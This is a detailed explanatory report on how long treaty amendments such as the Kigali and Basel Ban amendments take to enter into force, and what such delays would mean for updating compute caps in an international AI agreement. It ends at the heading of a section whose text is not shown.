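# How long treaty amendments take to enter into force, compared with the pace of AI progress

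## How a treaty amendment becomes binding, and what is compared with it

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and an amendment is a later change to its text. Agreeing on the new wording rarely puts it into effect. Under most treaties, each state must then formally consent, often with its parliament's approval, and the amendment has no legal force until enough states have done so. The Kigali Amendment, which cuts the use of a family of refrigerant gases, took a little over two years to go from agreed text to binding law. The Basel Ban Amendment, which forbids a group of mostly wealthy countries from exporting hazardous waste to the rest of the world, took twenty-four years.

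An international agreement on AI would probably contain numbers, such as a cap on the computation a developer may use on one model, and states would have to revise those numbers as the technology advanced. If they did so by amendment, the old numbers would remain law until states ratified the amendment.

The general rules on amendments come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took more than ten years to enter into force. Most of its rules are defaults, and a treaty's own closing articles, called final clauses, usually override them.

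### From proposal to entry into force

An amendment begins as a proposal, normally from a party, meaning a state that the treaty already binds. Many treaties then impose a notice period. Under the Basel Convention's amendment rules, reprinted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, the secretariat must send the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Norway's proposal to bring more plastic waste under the Convention reached the secretariat on 12 October 2018, according to the Basel Convention's *Proposed amendments*, and had to go out by the end of that month to be in time for a meeting in 2019. A delay counted from adoption leaves out this notice period and any negotiation before it.

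Adoption fixes the wording of an amendment. At an international conference, the default majority is two thirds of the states present and voting, but individual treaties can set different rules. Parties to the Basel Convention must first try for consensus and, if that fails, may adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a single negative vote blocks an amendment. Even after a unanimous adoption, each state can decline to be bound by the amendment.

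Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound, and acceptance and approval have the same legal effect. Only this international act counts towards entry into force, not the domestic decision to ratify. The *Treaty Handbook*, a guide by the United Nations' Treaty Section, describes the act as a document signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister, which takes effect when it reaches the depositary, the body that keeps the treaty. For the many treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, the document must reach UN headquarters in New York. If a parliament votes in March and the foreign ministry delivers the document in November, the ratification dates from November.

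In the early 1980s the United Nations asked governments about delays at this stage, and the Netherlands gave an unusually specific reply. It said that a treaty may need many ratifications, and that a state that supports the text may still have to change its domestic law before it can consent. Even where no new law is needed, a shortage of time and staff can delay ratification, because officials must explain the treaty to parliament and work out its likely effects. A missing ratification is therefore weak evidence that a state opposes the treaty. West Germany added that international organisations had achieved little by trying to hurry their members.

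The treaty's ratification threshold is the number of these documents needed for an amendment to take effect. Some treaties set a fixed number and others a share of the parties, such as three quarters under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change or a simple majority under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. A few have no collective threshold. Under the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, an amendment binds each state ninety days after that state ratifies it, regardless of whether others do.

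When the threshold is a share of the parties, the number of ratifications needed can change as states join the treaty. Unless the treaty specifies which parties to count, the Secretary-General counts all current parties, including those that joined after the amendment was adopted. For example, if a treaty has 120 parties and a three-quarters rule, an amendment needs 90 ratifications. If 40 more states join the treaty, it needs 120, so newcomers that don't ratify the amendment delay its entry into force. The wording of such clauses can also cause disputes. Parties to the Basel Convention disagreed so much about theirs that UN lawyers had to advise on it in 2004.

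Once enough states have ratified, there is usually a waiting period before entry into force, such as ninety days under the Kyoto Protocol or thirty under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This can be a small part of the total time. States adopted a recent new treaty, the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national waters, on 19 June 2023. The United Nations recorded that it met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025, with entry into force set for 17 January 2026. Collecting ratifications took twenty-seven months, compared with a waiting period of 120 days. Unlike the time needed for ratification, the length of the waiting period is known in advance because negotiators write it into the text.

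The parties to a treaty can sometimes also speed up an amendment's entry into force by requiring fewer ratifications. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a drafting guide, describes a 1999 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Amendments to the protocol ordinarily needed ratification by two thirds of the parties. Alarmed by the size of the ozone hole, the parties specified in this amendment that it would take effect on 1 January 2001 if twenty of them had ratified it by then, and otherwise ninety days after the twentieth ratification. The guide treats this as exceptional.

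Article 18 of the same United Nations convention of 1969 requires a state that has ratified an agreement to refrain, until it enters into force, from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". That condition weakens the duty when the wait is long. States may also agree to apply a text provisionally before it enters into force, though West Germany and Mexico both warned that some governments' constitutions prevent this.

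### Whom an amendment binds

An amendment that has entered into force usually binds only the parties that accepted it. Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out this rule and also gives every party the right to take part in negotiating the amendment. The old text continues to apply between a state that accepted the amendment and one that did not. Unless it indicates otherwise, a state that joins the treaty after the amendment has entered into force is bound by the new text in its relations with parties that accepted the amendment, and by the old text with those that did not.

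If a treaty between A, B and C caps the size of AI training runs, and only A and B ratify a lower cap, then A and B owe each other the lower cap, while C owes them only the original one. This split is tolerable for some subjects, such as customs, where a country can apply different rules to different partners. But a training run isn't directed at a particular partner, so A must apply the lower cap to all its runs to keep its promise to B, while C may go on training at the old limit. Binding only the countries that ratify protects C's right to refuse, as intended, but it also gives A and B a reason to wait and see what C does before they ratify.

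Having two versions of a treaty in force can also cause practical problems. In 1995 states adopted an amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that enlarged its expert committee from ten members to eighteen, and it entered into force in November 2002. Read literally, the amendment bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had eighteen members for those states and ten for the rest. The parties treated the amendment as binding on all of them.

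Treaties can avoid the problem by providing that an amendment binds every party once the threshold is met. For example, an amendment to the UN Charter binds all members once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. Some states may then be bound by rules they never accepted, and the United Nations guide notes that states are generally reluctant to allow this. If a treaty has no rule on when its amendments take effect, and the amending states set none, every state that negotiated the amendment must consent before it takes effect.

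### Amendments, protocols, annexes and new treaties

Four kinds of instrument can update international law on a subject, and people often cite figures for one in arguments about another. Diplomats have added to the confusion by using "amendment", "revision" and "modification" more or less interchangeably.

| Instrument | What states do | When it usually takes effect | Whom it usually binds |
|---|---|---|---|
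| Amendment | Change the articles of an existing treaty | After a set number or share of the parties ratify | Parties that ratified it |
| Added protocol | Attach a separate agreement to an existing treaty | After the ratifications that the protocol itself requires | States that join the protocol |
| Change to a technical annex | Rewrite a list or schedule at the back of a treaty | Automatically, some months after official notice | All parties except those that object in time |
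| New treaty | Write a free-standing agreement | After the ratifications that the treaty requires | States that join it |

The Basel Convention offers examples of all four, including an added protocol on liability and compensation. States adopted the Convention in March 1989, and it entered into force in May 1992, ninety days after the twentieth ratification, as the Basel Convention's *Convention Text* records. The Ban Amendment dates from 1995 and entered into force on 5 December 2019. The plastic-waste changes that Norway proposed altered only annexes; the parties adopted them in 2019, and they took effect on 1 January 2021. The Convention's own three years would have been a poor guide to how long amending it would take. The Ban Amendment took longer than the Convention partly because it needed ratification by three-quarters of a defined group, which is harder to obtain than twenty ratifications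 from anywhere in the world.

Annex changes take effect quickly because silence counts as consent. A change binds a party to the Basel Convention unless, within six months of the official notice, the party declares that it cannot accept it. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals allows a year for most of its annexes. Its central list of chemicals is an exception, which the parties amend by consensus, and the change takes effect for all of them on a date they choose.

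When the United Nations consulted governments on using this method for whole treaties, they disagreed. The Netherlands was in favour because it thought that a treaty gains weight once it is in force, and that other states then feel obliged to join. Australia and Mexico objected that automatic entry into force would conflict with constitutions that require legislation or parliamentary approval first. West Germany would accept it only for matters that governments may decide by themselves. The annex procedure in most treaties resembles the German position. Basel's annexes may contain only scientific, technical and administrative matter, and an annex that depends on an amendment cannot enter into force before the amendment does. The list of countries that the Ban Amendment covers is such an annex, so it entered into force only when the amendment did, in 2019.

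Some annexes are also slow to change. The Kyoto Protocol's Annexes A and B, which contain the gases and the countries' emission targets, can be changed only through the full amendment procedure. The negotiators limited the faster procedure to lists and forms, so it does not apply to targets that cost money to meet.

A protocol is legally a treaty in its own right, with its own members, and it can have its own amendments. The Kigali Amendment amends the Montreal Protocol, which belongs to the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (a separate treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). The two years Kigali took to enter into force therefore count as an amendment's delay, even though its parent treaty is called a protocol.

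### What an AI agreement would have to keep up with

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to produce a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. For the language models in common use, a standard estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and because the computation requires large amounts of physical hardware.

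Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level of capability. Better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods raise it. If efficiency improves threefold, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute. The gain is harder to measure than compute because it depends on which capability is held fixed and at what scale.

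A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may only require notifying a regulator, or it may forbid the training run. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and attaches extra duties to it. Legislators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which matter more to them but are harder to measure.

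As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap permits more capable models. Suppose that states adopt a cap of 10^25 FLOP because models above it can do something dangerous, and that efficiency then improves tenfold. A developer can now build an equally dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP, well below the cap. In general, if efficiency has improved by a factor of E since adoption, a cap of T permits models that would have needed T × E when the cap was chosen, and negotiators would have to lower it to T ÷ E to keep its original effect. A notification threshold has the same problem, but it can also cover too many models, because as developers buy more hardware, ordinary models cross the threshold and the regulator receives many notifications that nobody intended to require.

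States can correct the number by amendment, but they have to choose the new number when they adopt the amendment, based on what they know about algorithms at that time. The amendment binds no state until it has the required ratifications, so the relevant comparison is how much AI changes between adoption and entry into force.

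## Measuring a delay stage by stage: the Basel Ban and Kigali amendments

The Kigali Amendment entered into force 2.2 years after it was adopted, and the Basel Ban Amendment took 24.2 years. Breaking each delay into stages shows that the two figures measure rather different things.

### Kigali: a delay that the text fixed in advance

The Kigali Amendment brings hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Montreal Protocol. Manufacturers had adopted these gases in cooling equipment to replace ozone-depleting substances, but HFCs turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), gives 17 November 2017 as the date the amendment met its condition of twenty ratifications and 1 January 2019 as the date of its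 entry into force. Collecting the ratifications took 398 days and the wait after that took 410, for a total of 808 days.

The United Nations' treaty-series record, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), shows no ratifications for the first five and a half months. Mali ratified first, on 31 March 2017, and by the end of October there were ten ratifications. Ten more followed in the week of 13 to 17 November. Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago both deposited theirs on 17 November, which took the total over the threshold, as the sustainable-development institute IISD (2019) reported.

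The remaining 410 days were due to the amendment's final clause, not slow ratification. The clause set 1 January 2019 as the date of entry into force, provided that twenty parties had ratified by then. If they had not, the amendment would have taken effect on the ninetieth day after the twentieth ratification. Under the ninety-day rule alone, it would have entered into force on 15 February 2018, 488 days after adoption.

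So 808 days was the shortest delay the text allowed. The amendment would have entered into force on the same date whether the twentieth ratification had arrived in January 2017 or on the last day of 2018. By the start of 2019 it had 65 ratifications, more than three times the 20 it needed. Kigali's 2.2-year delay is therefore good evidence of how much time the negotiators wanted to give governments and industry, but not of how quickly states can ratify.

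The notice also contains a second date. The amendment changes Article 4 of the Protocol, which controls trade with countries outside the treaty, and those changes enter into force only on 1 January 2033. They required seventy ratifications, and Chad deposited the seventieth instrument on 26 March 2019. (If the European Union's instrument does not count alongside those of its members, the seventieth was Montenegro's, four weeks later.) The trade provisions will still enter into force 5,922 days, or 16.2 years, after adoption. The amendment therefore has two entry-into-force delays, and a table with a single row for Kigali omits the longer one.

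### The Basel Ban: a threshold that moved

The Basel Ban began as an ordinary decision of the parties. In March 1994 they agreed by consensus to stop exports of hazardous waste from members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to all other states. The decision applied immediately to waste for final disposal and from 1 January 1998 to waste for recycling. According to *Ban Amendment*, an account by the Basel Action Network, which campaigned for the ban, opponents then argued that the decision had no legal force unless it became part of the Convention. The parties therefore adopted it again, as a formal amendment, on 22 September 1995.

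Croatia deposited the decisive ratification on 6 September 2019, and the amendment entered into force ninety days later, on 5 December. It took 8,750 days to reach the threshold and 8,840 days in total to enter into force. The waiting period made up about one per cent of the delay, compared with half for the Kigali amendment.

One reason for the delay was that the parties disagreed for sixteen years about how many of them had to accept the amendment. The United Nations treaty-series record, *Amendment to the Basel Convention*, quotes the Convention as requiring acceptance "by at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". Taken literally, this is circular, because it counts only parties that have already accepted the amendment. Governments argued over two workable readings. The "fixed time" reading applies the fraction to the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted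 in September 1995. There were 87, so 66 had to ratify. The "current time" reading applies it to all the parties at the time of counting.

In March 2004 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs chose the second reading, in line with the depositary's usual practice. The Convention then had 159 parties, so the amendment needed 120 ratifications. Two months later the Office added that neither the clause nor its negotiating record helped settle the matter. By 2007 it had made clear that the depositary would follow another reading if the parties formally agreed on one, as the Basel Convention's extracts from the advice show. Campaigners pressed the same point at the next conference. In *Intervention BAN Amendment*, they complained that the ban was still not law, although it had 63 ratifications, more than three times the number that had brought the Convention itself into force.

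The table shows how far the amendment was from its ratification target under the current-time reading. The numbers of parties come from figures that the UN lawyers, the European Commission and the Convention's secretariat gave at the time. The ratification counts are based on the dates in the treaty-series record.

| Date | Parties to the Convention | Ratifications needed | Ratifications received | Shortfall |
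|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2004 | 159 | 120 | 44 | 76 |
| July 2011 | 175 | 132 | 69 | 63 |
| September 2019 | 187 | 141 | 97 | 44 |

Over those fifteen years the amendment gained 53 ratifications, but the gap to the target narrowed by only 32 because new parties kept raising the target. The dispute may also have discouraged governments from ratifying. Twelve governments ratified in 2004, six in 2005 and none in 2007. The dates alone can't establish the cause, though, and the states most willing to ratify may already have done so.

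Indonesia and Switzerland broke the deadlock by holding three informal meetings in 2009 and 2010 and proposing the fixed-time reading, which the tenth Conference of the Parties adopted. The decision, reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, limits the interpretation to this treaty and notes that it compels nobody to ratify the ban.

The conference took place in 2011, as the Convention's secretariat says, although the Basel Action Network's account dates it to 2010. The database entry for the decision, Basel Convention (2011), gives the date as 17 October 2011. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2011), which set out how the European Union should vote at the conference, dates from July of that year.

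The settlement halved the requirement, from 132 ratifications to 66, yet the amendment took almost eight more years to enter into force. Under the new rule, ratifications by the European Union and by states that had joined the Convention after 1995 no longer counted, so the total could rise without bringing entry into force any closer. A tally in the Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box* lists 75 ratifications, of which only 51 counted. The tally is undated, but the dates in the treaty-series record place it in 2013. Fifteen more ratifications had to come from the 36 remaining states of the 1995 group.

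Without the settlement of the dispute over a few words in the final clauses, the amendment would still be pending after more than 31 years, instead of having entered into force after 24. InforMEA, a portal that compiles data from treaty secretariats, lists 104 parties to the amendment, 37 short of three quarters of the Convention's membership in 2019.

### Whom the ban bound in 2019, and who had acted already

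*Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (Niang, 2019) lists ten large states that had not ratified when Croatia did: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Russia, India, Brazil and Mexico. The absence of Russia, India and Brazil mattered less, because the amendment restricts exports only from members of the OECD and the European Union and from Liechtenstein. The other seven are in that group, though the United States could not have ratified because it has never joined the Convention.

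The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms that the ban binds only the parties that accepted it. When it entered into force on 5 December 2019, it bound nearly all of Europe and a few other exporters such as Chile and Turkey. Mexico accepted it in May 2022, and Brazil and Thailand ratified it in March 2023. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention*, whose most recent entry dates from 2024, does not list Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand or South Korea as parties.

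Inside the European Union, by contrast, the ban had applied for more than two decades by then. EU law already prohibited exports of waste for final disposal to countries outside the OECD. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 120/97* (1997) also prohibited exports of hazardous waste to those countries for recycling and recovery from 1 January 1998. That was 832 days after the parties adopted the amendment, about as long as Kigali took to enter into force. The EU formally accepted the amendment on 30 September 1997, eight months after passing the regulation.

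Where governments supported the treaty and acted quickly, at least part of the credit belongs to the 1994 decision, which required no ratification. The regulation refers to both that decision and the amendment, and the Commission's proposal appeared in the EU's official journal on 30 June 1995, almost three months before the parties adopted the amendment. The amendment may have added little more than a legal guarantee against reversal.

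Countries outside Europe also acted early. The Basel Convention secretariat noted in *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) that, by the time the threshold was reached, many developed countries had banned exports and many developing countries had banned imports. The Basel Action Network counts 35 of the 41 states in the exporting group as having ratified the ban or written it into national law. The long legal delay therefore overstates how long hazardous waste could move freely, though much less so for the exporters that held out.

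The Ban Amendment, as printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (2024), requires exporters to phase out shipments for recovery by 31 December 1997, almost 22 years before the amendment entered into force. The outdated deadline did no great harm, because a total ban means the same thing in any year. A cap chosen to suit the technology of 1997 would have been much less useful in 2019.

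### Where to start and stop the clock

Counting from the first proposal covers the whole wait for a legal answer to a problem. For Kigali, this adds about seven years of negotiation, according to the summary in *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an entry in the online environmental law database ECOLEX. The total is roughly nine years. For the Basel Ban, the delay is 25.7 years if counted from the decision of March 1994. But proposals are hard to date consistently. A government may raise an idea informally, submit a draft, withdraw it and submit another, and the 1994 decision did not propose an amendment. Adoption is easier to date because it happens on a single day, which the depositary records.

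The choice of end date matters more. Measuring to the ratification threshold shows how long states took to ratify, but leaves out any waiting period written into the text. Measuring to entry into force includes that period and shows how long the old rules remained the law. Entry into force is the better default for comparing treaties with a changing technology, because reaching the threshold doesn't by itself let a government enforce an amendment. Where the text sets a calendar date for entry into force, as Kigali's does, the threshold date needs to appear beside it.

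Neither date shows whether the important countries have joined. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) gives the dates for four large economies: the European Union approved the amendment in September 2018, China accepted it in June 2021, India ratified it in September 2021 and the United States ratified it on 31 October 2022. Kigali therefore took 2,207 days, or about six years, from adoption until all four had joined. Choosing which countries to count is a judgement, and it has to depend on the treaty's subject. For HFCs they would be the main producers and users, for hazardous waste the exporters, and for AI the states where developers can carry out the largest training runs. The Basel Ban has not passed this test, because several of the exporters it was meant to restrain have never accepted it.

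For any single country, the delay lasts until the amendment binds that country. *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026), from the refrigeration institute IIR, reports that Madagascar became the 174th to ratify Kigali in August 2026. The amendment takes effect there on 8 November 2026, ten years after adoption. Spain applied the amendment provisionally from January 2022 but accepted it only in June 2023, so a count based on ratification dates puts Spain's compliance more than a year too late.

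The last option is to measure the delay until countries first have to act. Developed countries had to begin cutting HFCs in 2019, the year the Kigali Amendment entered into force. A first group of developing countries must freeze its consumption from 2024 and a second from 2028, about seven and eleven years after the amendment was adopted. The Basel Ban has no such steps, because its only deadline passed long before it entered into force.

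| What is measured | Kigali Amendment | Basel Ban Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Start of negotiations to entry into force | About 9 years | 25.7 years, from the decision of March 1994 |
| Adoption to threshold | 398 days (1.1 years) | 8,750 days (24.0 years) |
| Adoption to entry into force | 808 days (2.2 years) | 8,840 days (24.2 years) |
| Adoption to entry into force of the trade provisions | 5,922 days (16.2 years) | Does not apply |
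| Adoption to ratification by the states that matter | 2,207 days (6.0 years), for China, India, the EU and the US | Not reached after more than 28 years, for the exporting states |
| Adoption to first binding obligation | 2.2 years for developed countries; about 7 or 11 for developing ones | 24.2 years |
| Adoption to a full ban in EU law | Does not apply | 832 days (2.3 years) |

The Basel Ban took 22 times as long as Kigali on the threshold measure, 11 times as long on the entry-into-force measure, and about three times as long counting from the start of negotiations. Defensible figures can make treaties look either slow or quick, so a delay reported without its start and end points is close to meaningless.

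The two amendments also had very different ratification thresholds, and the ratification dates allow a rough correction for this. If the Basel Ban had needed only twenty ratifications, as Kigali did, it would have reached its threshold in 2000, between four and five years after adoption. If Kigali had needed three quarters of the 197 parties that the Montreal Protocol had in 2016, it would have reached its threshold with its 148th ratification in the first half of 2023, more than six years after adoption. This assumes that governments would have ratified on the same days under a different rule, which is doubtful, since a ratification that completes a threshold is worth more effort than one that doesn't. If they had, the stricter rule would have multiplied Kigali's time to threshold by about six, and Basel would still have taken nearly four times as long under the same rule.

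### Errors in the recorded dates

ECOLEX dates the Kigali Amendment to 29 November 2016, forty-five days after its adoption on 15 October. The depositary's notice and the British government's official print, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), both give the correct date. It isn't clear where ECOLEX got its date. According to the status page, the United Nations' *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal*, the UN Secretary-General received the adopted text on 15 November and the depositary announced the adoption on 23 November, so neither event matches the ECOLEX date.

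Using the wrong date shortens Kigali's entry-into-force delay from 808 days to 763, and its time to threshold from 398 days to 353, an 11 per cent error in the second figure. The same 45-day error would be negligible in a delay of twenty-four years, but it matters more for the short delays that people cite as proof that treaties can move fast.

Other errors are larger. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Sierra Leone as ratifying the Basel Ban on 15 June 2000, while the UN's record gives 15 June 2020. The Dutch date is wrong, because the same entry shows the amendment taking effect for Sierra Leone on 13 September 2020, ninety days after the later date. Similarly, ECOLEX lists Kigali as in force for Poland from 1 January 2019, but Poland deposited its ratification six days later and the amendment took effect there only in April.

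The depositary's records also contain conflicting dates. The treaty-series record for Kigali dates Liberia's ratification to 14 August 2019, while the later status list gives 12 July 2020. None of these discrepancies changes the date on which either amendment reached its threshold, but one could if the count were closer.

Checking each ratification against the waiting period will catch many such mistakes, since the two dates must be the right number of days apart. It can't catch a wrong adoption date, because no treaty fixes the interval between adoption and the first ratification. The only safe source for that date is the depositary's notice or the report of the meeting where the parties adopted the text.

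## Delays in other environmental, trade and health treaties

The table below compares fifteen more amendments with Kigali and the Basel Ban. Where possible, it includes whole groups of related amendments, such as all four Montreal Protocol amendments before Kigali, because the best-known amendments tend to be unusually quick or slow.

The dates in the first five rows come from the UN's depositary records and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003). Those in the sixth come from *3000 days and still counting* (Larouche-Maltais and Abdellatif, 2023), an article for the UN's trade and development body. The other nine rows use commonly cited years rather than dates from depositary notices, so each of those delays could be off by up to a year.

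| Amendment | Adopted | Ratifications needed | Entered into force | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Montreal Protocol, London Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 20 | 10 August 1992 | 2.1 |
| Montreal Protocol, Copenhagen Amendment | 25 November 1992 | 20 | 14 June 1994 | 1.5 |
| Montreal Protocol, Montreal Amendment | 17 September 1997 | 20 | 10 November 1999 | 2.1 |
| Montreal Protocol, Beijing Amendment | 3 December 1999 | 20 | 25 February 2002 | 2.2 |
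| Kyoto Protocol, Doha Amendment (emission targets) | 8 December 2012 | Three quarters of parties | 31 December 2020 | 8.1 |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), Trade Facilitation Agreement (customs procedures) | 27 November 2014 | Two thirds of members | 22 February 2017 | 2.2 |
| CITES (trade in endangered species), Bonn amendment | 1979 | Two thirds of parties at adoption | 1987 | about 8 |
| CITES, Gaborone amendment | 1983 | Two thirds of parties at adoption | 2013 | about 30 |
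| Espoo Convention (cross-border environmental assessment), first amendment | 2001 | Three quarters of parties at adoption | 2014 | about 13 |
| Espoo Convention, second amendment | 2004 | Three quarters of parties at adoption | 2017 | about 13 |
| Aarhus Convention (public access to environmental decisions), amendment on modified organisms | 2005 | Three quarters of parties at adoption | 2025 | about 20 |
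| WTO, amendment to TRIPS (the agreement on intellectual property) | 2005 | Two thirds of members | 2017 | about 11 |
| London Protocol (dumping at sea), carbon dioxide exports | 2009 | Two thirds of parties | Still pending in 2025 | more than 15 |
| London Protocol, marine geoengineering | 2013 | Two thirds of parties | Still pending in 2025 | more than 11 |
| International Health Regulations, 2024 amendments | 2024 | None, but states may reject | 2025 | about 1 |

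### The four ozone amendments before Kigali

The four ozone amendments entered into force faster than any other group in the table, and each needed only twenty ratifications. The UN's drafting guide describes that threshold as exceptional in the 1999 amendment, but the three earlier ones had it too. For example, the United Nations record shows that Canada's ratification of the Copenhagen amendment on 16 March 1994 was the twentieth, and that the amendment entered into force ninety days later.

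Each amendment also contained a target date for entry into force, and all four missed it.

| Amendment | Target date | Days late | Days from adoption to the twentieth ratification |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| London | 1 January 1992 | 222 | 683 |
| Copenhagen | 1 January 1994 | 164 | 476 |
| Montreal | 1 January 1999 | 313 | 694 |
| Beijing | 1 January 2001 | 420 | 725 |

Canada accepted the London Amendment six days after its adoption, and New Zealand did so three months later (United Nations, 1990). No other state had joined them when the parties met again in 1991. The parties urged all states to ratify in time for January 1992 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision III/1*), but the twentieth ratification came in May of that year.

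The Kigali Amendment received the twenty ratifications it needed in 398 days, faster than any of the four earlier amendments to the Montreal Protocol. Its total delay was still longer than all but Beijing's, because negotiators set the earliest date it could take effect more than two years after adoption, compared with thirteen to eighteen months for the earlier amendments. The similar total delays across the five amendments therefore don't reflect the faster ratification of Kigali.

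The Copenhagen Amendment reached the required twenty ratifications before some of the largest economies had joined. The United States was among the first twenty, but the European Union ratified in November 1995, India in March 2003 and China in April 2003. It took 10.4 years from adoption for all four to join, compared with 6.0 years for the Kigali Amendment. Russia ratified in December 2005. The last to ratify, in October 2012, was South Sudan, which did not exist when the amendment was adopted.

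Late ratification of one amendment could also delay the next. A state can ratify the Montreal Amendment, which the United Nations circulated in 1997, only if it has already ratified the Copenhagen Amendment or does so at the same time. China did not ratify Copenhagen until 2003, so it could not have joined the Montreal Amendment before then.

### Two trade amendments under the same rule

The World Trade Organization's members adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, as an amendment to the organisation's founding treaty. It needed acceptance by two thirds of them, a much higher bar than twenty, and still took only 2.2 years. (Larouche-Maltais and Abdellatif print the date of entry into force as 22 February 2021, but they also give the delay as 27 months, which puts it in 2017.)

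Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, ratified after 11 days, Singapore after 42 and the United States after 57. Developed countries averaged 359 days, developing countries 832 and the least developed countries 1,278. Developed countries were the fastest even though they had to comply in full as soon as the agreement applied to them, while the others could phase in their obligations. Seven members had still not ratified after 3,000 days. The averages include only members that have ratified, so the true figures for the slower groups must be higher.

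The World Trade Organization's TRIPS amendment took about eleven years to enter into force, also with a two-thirds threshold. It lets countries produce patented medicines under a compulsory licence, without the patent owner's consent, and export them to countries that cannot make their own. A temporary waiver had allowed such exports since 2003, so members lost little by not ratifying the amendment. The threshold alone is a poor predictor of the delay.

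### Doha: law for the last day of an eight-year period

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for wealthy countries over fixed periods, the first of which ended in 2012. The Doha Amendment set new targets for 2013 to 2020. The parties adopted it on 8 December 2012, just over three weeks before the new period began, so it was bound to enter into force late.

The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by 144 states, not counting the European Union's acceptance, according to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat. After five years it had 95, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications*. Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, and Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reported that it did so hours before the deadline. According to the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*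 (2020), the amendment would enter into force ninety days later, on 31 December 2020. If Nigeria had accepted it one day later, it would have entered into force on 1 January 2021, after the period it governed had ended.

The new targets were therefore binding law for one day out of 2,922. Ratifying still had some use, because a Kyoto target limits a country's total emissions over the whole period, and officials can check that total afterwards. But the amendment did not legally require governments to meet their targets during the years when they could still have changed their emissions. A limit on single acts would not have even this retrospective use. If states had adopted a cap on individual AI training runs in 2012 and it had entered into force on the last day of 2020, every run in between would have been lawful and impossible to undo.

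Governments could meet their Doha targets voluntarily, so the eight years the amendment took to enter into force do not measure how long they waited to cut emissions. The number of ratifications had risen slowly to 148 by June 2022, when ratifying could no longer affect what any government did during the commitment period.

### The Health Regulations: silence as consent

The International Health Regulations require countries to detect and report outbreaks that could spread across borders. The World Health Organization's assembly can amend the regulations without collecting ratifications, because countries that do not object are treated as having consented. The same is true of amendments to the Basel Convention's annexes.

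The assembly adopted its latest amendments in June 2024, and the organisation notified governments that September. States then had ten months to object. The amendments took effect for nearly all of them in September 2025, a year after the notice. Because the amendments did not have to meet a threshold, everyone knew the date in advance, and a government too busy to deal with them could not delay them.

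Counting silence as acceptance helps when governments are slow to act, but those that oppose an amendment can still reject it. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and is not bound by them. It only had to send a notice in time, which is easier than persuading a blocking minority to withhold ratification. The procedure keeps the delay short for the group as a whole, but does not ensure that the most important members will be bound.

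### The London Protocol: applying an amendment that is not in force

The London Protocol restricts dumping waste at sea and bans its parties from exporting waste to other countries for that purpose. The ban covered carbon dioxide meant for storage under the seabed, so a country without suitable rock offshore could not send its carbon dioxide to a neighbour that had some. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to allow such exports. To enter into force, it needed ratification by two thirds of them, and by 2025 it was still far short.

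Norway and the Netherlands, which had an interest in storage projects, proposed a way round this. In 2019 the parties agreed that any of them could apply the amendment provisionally after depositing a declaration, and both countries have since done so. International law had permitted provisional application all along, but the parties took ten years to agree to use it, so the delay between adoption and the first lawful exports between willing states is at least ten years. The amendment itself has still not entered into force.

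Provisional application suited this amendment because it relaxes a rule. An exporter and an importer can both benefit from it at once, whatever other parties do. The protocol's other pending amendment, from 2013, would regulate marine geoengineering, such as adding iron to the ocean so that plankton absorb more carbon. A state that applied it early would restrict its own companies and scientists while those of other states remained free. Governments therefore have much less reason to apply a restriction early, such as a lower cap on AI training, than to apply a permission early.

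### Adjustments: the Montreal Protocol's quicker route

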